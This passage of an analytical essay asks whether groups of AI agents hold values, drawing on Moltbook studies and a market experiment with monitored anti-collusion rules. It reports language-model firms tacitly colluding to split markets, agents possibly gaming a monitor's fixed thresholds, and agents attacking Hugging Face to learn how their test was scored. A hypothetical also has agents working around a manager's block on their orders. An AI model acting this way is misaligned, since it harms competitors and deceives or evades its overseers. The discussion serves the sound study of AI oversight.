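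But a community that survives because its members are benevolent need not value anything itself. The researchers gave the residents their values, and they did not show that the community itself pursued any particular population size. A town may likewise flourish because its people are kind, even if it has no policy of flourishing. Before calling the community itself benevolent, we would want to see shared arrangements for helping residents in trouble, such as a common store of food that new residents kept up after the founders had gone.

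Scarcity also shaped the results. Removing benevolence might do much less harm if resources were more plentiful. Because the agents' values came from instructions, the experiment cannot show whether agents would keep those values if the instructions changed.

### Who was speaking on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, it contained debates about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crabs and moulting. Many people took this as a sign that a society of AI agents was developing beliefs and purposes of its own.

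Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of it. Security researchers had already found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists found that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li looked at the timing of posts for signs of human involvement. The software that ran the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An owner who told an agent to post at once would break this pattern.

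Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give more than 1. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were in the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent were in the human-influenced group, and the rest were in between.

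Li then traced six popular themes to the first agent that posted about each. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach shut the site down for about two days.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | How many times more common before the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 |
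| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2 |
| "My human" | Unclear | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Unclear | 1.6 |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Agents probably picked up the habit of writing about "my human" from the site's instructions, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

The evidence makes it unreasonable to cite Crustafarianism as a religion that AI agents founded by themselves. It shows less clearly how much people controlled. Li had no posts known to come from a person, so nobody could check the classification directly. The main check was the shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials. Li gives contradictory accounts of what happened next, stating in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the regularly scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. The themes may also have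 become less common simply because a craze had passed.

In any case, regular timing would not prove that an agent acts independently of its owner. An agent that posts every four hours may be following a file in which its owner told it to preach. *When Agents Talk* compares such an agent to a programmable persona, though it adds that some owners leave their agents a good deal of freedom. At best, Li's method can distinguish an owner's prompting at the moment of posting from instructions the owner wrote earlier.

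Even the unprompted posts show little sign of a group agent. According to Li, almost 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only about 1 per cent of cases. Moltbook as a whole had no procedure for forming collective views. In that respect it resembled the general public, which Pettit contrasted with groups that undertake to be consistent. It was also unclear who the members were. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments Li analysed and often posted within seconds of one another, which Li takes as evidence that one person controlled all four.

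### A convention, a drift and an aim

The agents in the naming game acquired a convention. Each used M because the others did, and Q would have worked just as well if everyone had used it. A convention can be very stable even if its followers have no reason for it beyond matching one another. A country does not value the left just because people there drive on it. A convention can support a value, as a company's habit of copying the safety officer into every letter may support safety, but we would need separate evidence that the company values safety.

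Moltbook's later history is an example of statistical drift, in which a group's output changes steadily although nothing in the group steers it. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) analysed posts and comments from 30,076 regularly active agents over nearly five months. To compare meanings, they used a program that represents each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. Week by week, each agent's output became less varied, and the agents' outputs became slightly more alike and moved a little further from what people were writing on Reddit.

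A minority of agents stayed unusual. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. The owners of the more original agents tended to value novelty, supply a wide range of material and change it when the output became repetitive. The study was observational, so it cannot show whether this attention caused the originality. But the finding fits the view that agents become more alike when left to themselves and that owners can counteract this.

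Moltbook drifted towards conformity without aiming for it. Nothing suggests that the other agents would try to suppress strange new material if a few owners added it, and Lai and colleagues found that communities with more original agents also had more varied output from everyone else. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) mentions reports that agents shift towards the kind of content that earns upvotes. That shift looks more purposeful, but it could still be many agents separately copying what succeeds.

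An aim becomes visible when something blocks it. If ACME's purchasing agents aim to keep a cheap supplier and a manager blocks their orders, they will look for another way to buy from it, perhaps by splitting the orders or finding a reseller. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar idea precise by requiring that a model of the group as one decision-maker predict how the group responds to interventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to share a purpose, mainly to learn how their test was scored. Such an aim can end with the task, but a value has to carry over to other tasks and persist even when the group has to give something up for it.

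Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that values can arise from how agents interact and organise themselves. Their example is a group that becomes decentralised when it divides its work by role, which they say embodies resistance to monopolies of power. But a decentralised group may have no tendency to stay that way, so its structure alone is weak evidence that it has this value. The claim would be much more plausible if the group reassigned an agent that started to take over the others' work, even though this slowed everyone down.

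### Written principles and monitored rules

Designers who want a group to behave well can also write rules for it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written principle is enough or whether somebody has to enforce it. Two language models each ran a firm in a market with two products. Every round, they decided how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. The models could not communicate, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits.

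Firms in this position can earn more by quietly dividing the market, so that each takes one product and leaves the other alone. The researchers measured this partly by the concentration of each product's market. They added the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 if two firms split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. They compared this figure, and a measure of how far each firm specialised, with the levels expected if each firm chose its best response without cooperating. They then graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

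The firms played under three conditions. In the first, they had no rules about collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions included fixed principles that forbade it. In the third, one program monitored the market for signs of collusion and another imposed penalties. A firm might first get a warning, then lose 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and eventually face suspension. It could also earn credits for competing properly again. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

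| | No rules | Written principles | Monitored rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written principles made no reliable difference to collusion overall. They seem to have reduced it with Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs. The monitored rules reduced collusion in every pairing. For most of these firms, the written principles were like ACME's environmental policy, which nobody in production had to follow.

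Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss if it does. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 200. A firm that cares only about profit will then compete. The researchers say that compliance can be a firm's best strategy even if it has not adopted any value. The same is true of Alder, the furniture chain that closes on Sundays when the fine makes opening unprofitable.

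The firms did not comply smoothly either. The programs issued 427 fines in the 90 monitored runs, and 81 of those runs included at least one warning, fine or suspension. A more serious worry is that the monitor tracked concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure success, so a firm could learn to keep those two figures down and still hold back output in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

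The experiment also provides little evidence about values that developers instil through training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that their written principles appeared only in a prompt, unlike the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its models. A model might be more likely to follow a principle that has shaped its dispositions, even when breaking it would be profitable.

### Separating the model from the rules

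An investigator can find out how much of a group's good conduct comes from its rules by varying the rules and the model separately. Suppose she gives two groups of agents, one running on model A and the other on model B, many chances to fix prices with a competitor. She tests each with and without the group's rules. The invented figures below show how often they refuse.

| | With rules | Without rules | Effect of the rules |
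|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | +40 points |
| Model B | 93% | 50% | +43 points |
| Effect of using A instead of B | +2 points | +5 points | |

On average, the rules raise the refusal rate by 41.5 percentage points, while using model A instead of model B raises it by 3.5. The rules raise model B's rate by 3 points more than model A's. If she ran each combination 100 times, chance alone could easily produce the differences between the models, but not the effect of the rules.

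ACME could therefore replace A with B and keep almost all of the group's good conduct. If it kept A but deleted the rules, the group would collude nine times as often. The group still refuses to collude after all its members are replaced, which is what people look for when they say a company has kept its values for a century.

The figures show only that A and B are alike, not that the model hardly matters. Both refuse about half the time without rules, and both evidently follow the rules when they have them. A model C that ignored instructions might refuse 10 per cent of the time with or without the rules. The rules add 40 points only if the group's members are disposed to follow them, so it is misleading to attribute a large share of the value to the rules and a small share to the model.

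In the market experiment, the effect of monitored rules varied more from model to model. The rules lowered the average grade by 1.67 for Grok-4 Fast but by less than 0.9 for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) applies the same kind of design to agents on Moltbook and varies their personality as well as their model and rules. One of its rule files contains instructions to avoid strong opinions and not to act when in doubt. An agent with that file would probably look modest on any model that followed it.

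### Whether a value in the rules belongs to the system

Whether the system gives weight to competition depends partly on what counts as part of it. If it consists only of the two firms in the market experiment, the rules and the monitor are outside it, and the firms' restraint is enforced from outside. If it also includes the monitor and the program that imposes penalties, it reliably gives weight to competition, even though the firms' total profit was about 16 per cent lower with monitored rules than with no rules, partly because of the fines.

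There has to be a reason for drawing the boundary in one place, or one could draw it wherever it gives the answer one wants. French's idea of a decision structure suggests that a rule belongs to a group if the group uses it to reach its decisions. The rules in ACME's purchasing group pass this test if the coordinator must apply them before placing an order. The monitor in the market experiment fails it, because the two firms are rivals that make separate decisions, and the monitor only punishes them afterwards.

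ACME's engineers wrote the rules, but that is not a good reason to deny that the group has the value, just as it wouldn't be for a company whose founders wrote its rules. A better reason for doubt is that the agents may do nothing to extend or repair the rules, which was the test for Birch's charter. Suppose ACME's agents have a rule against discussing prices with competitors, and a competitor's agent begins to signal its prices through the size of its orders. If the purchasing group recognizes this as the same offence and gives up the profitable exchange, it is doing more than following the wording of its rule. If it accepts the signals because no rule mentions order sizes, then it was avoiding collusion only because of the rule.

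If the agents lack the authority to change their rules, they might report the gap to a human manager, who then closes it. The group that maintains the value would then include the manager. Calling it the AI agents' value would credit them with her work, though it may well be one of ACME's values.

A designer may have good reasons not to let the agents change the rules. Agents that can extend a rule against collusion can usually also weaken it, and the same bad argument could persuade all twelve copies of one model. The firms in the market experiment could not alter their rules. Fixed rules may make a group safer, but they also give it fewer ways to show that it would follow them on its own.
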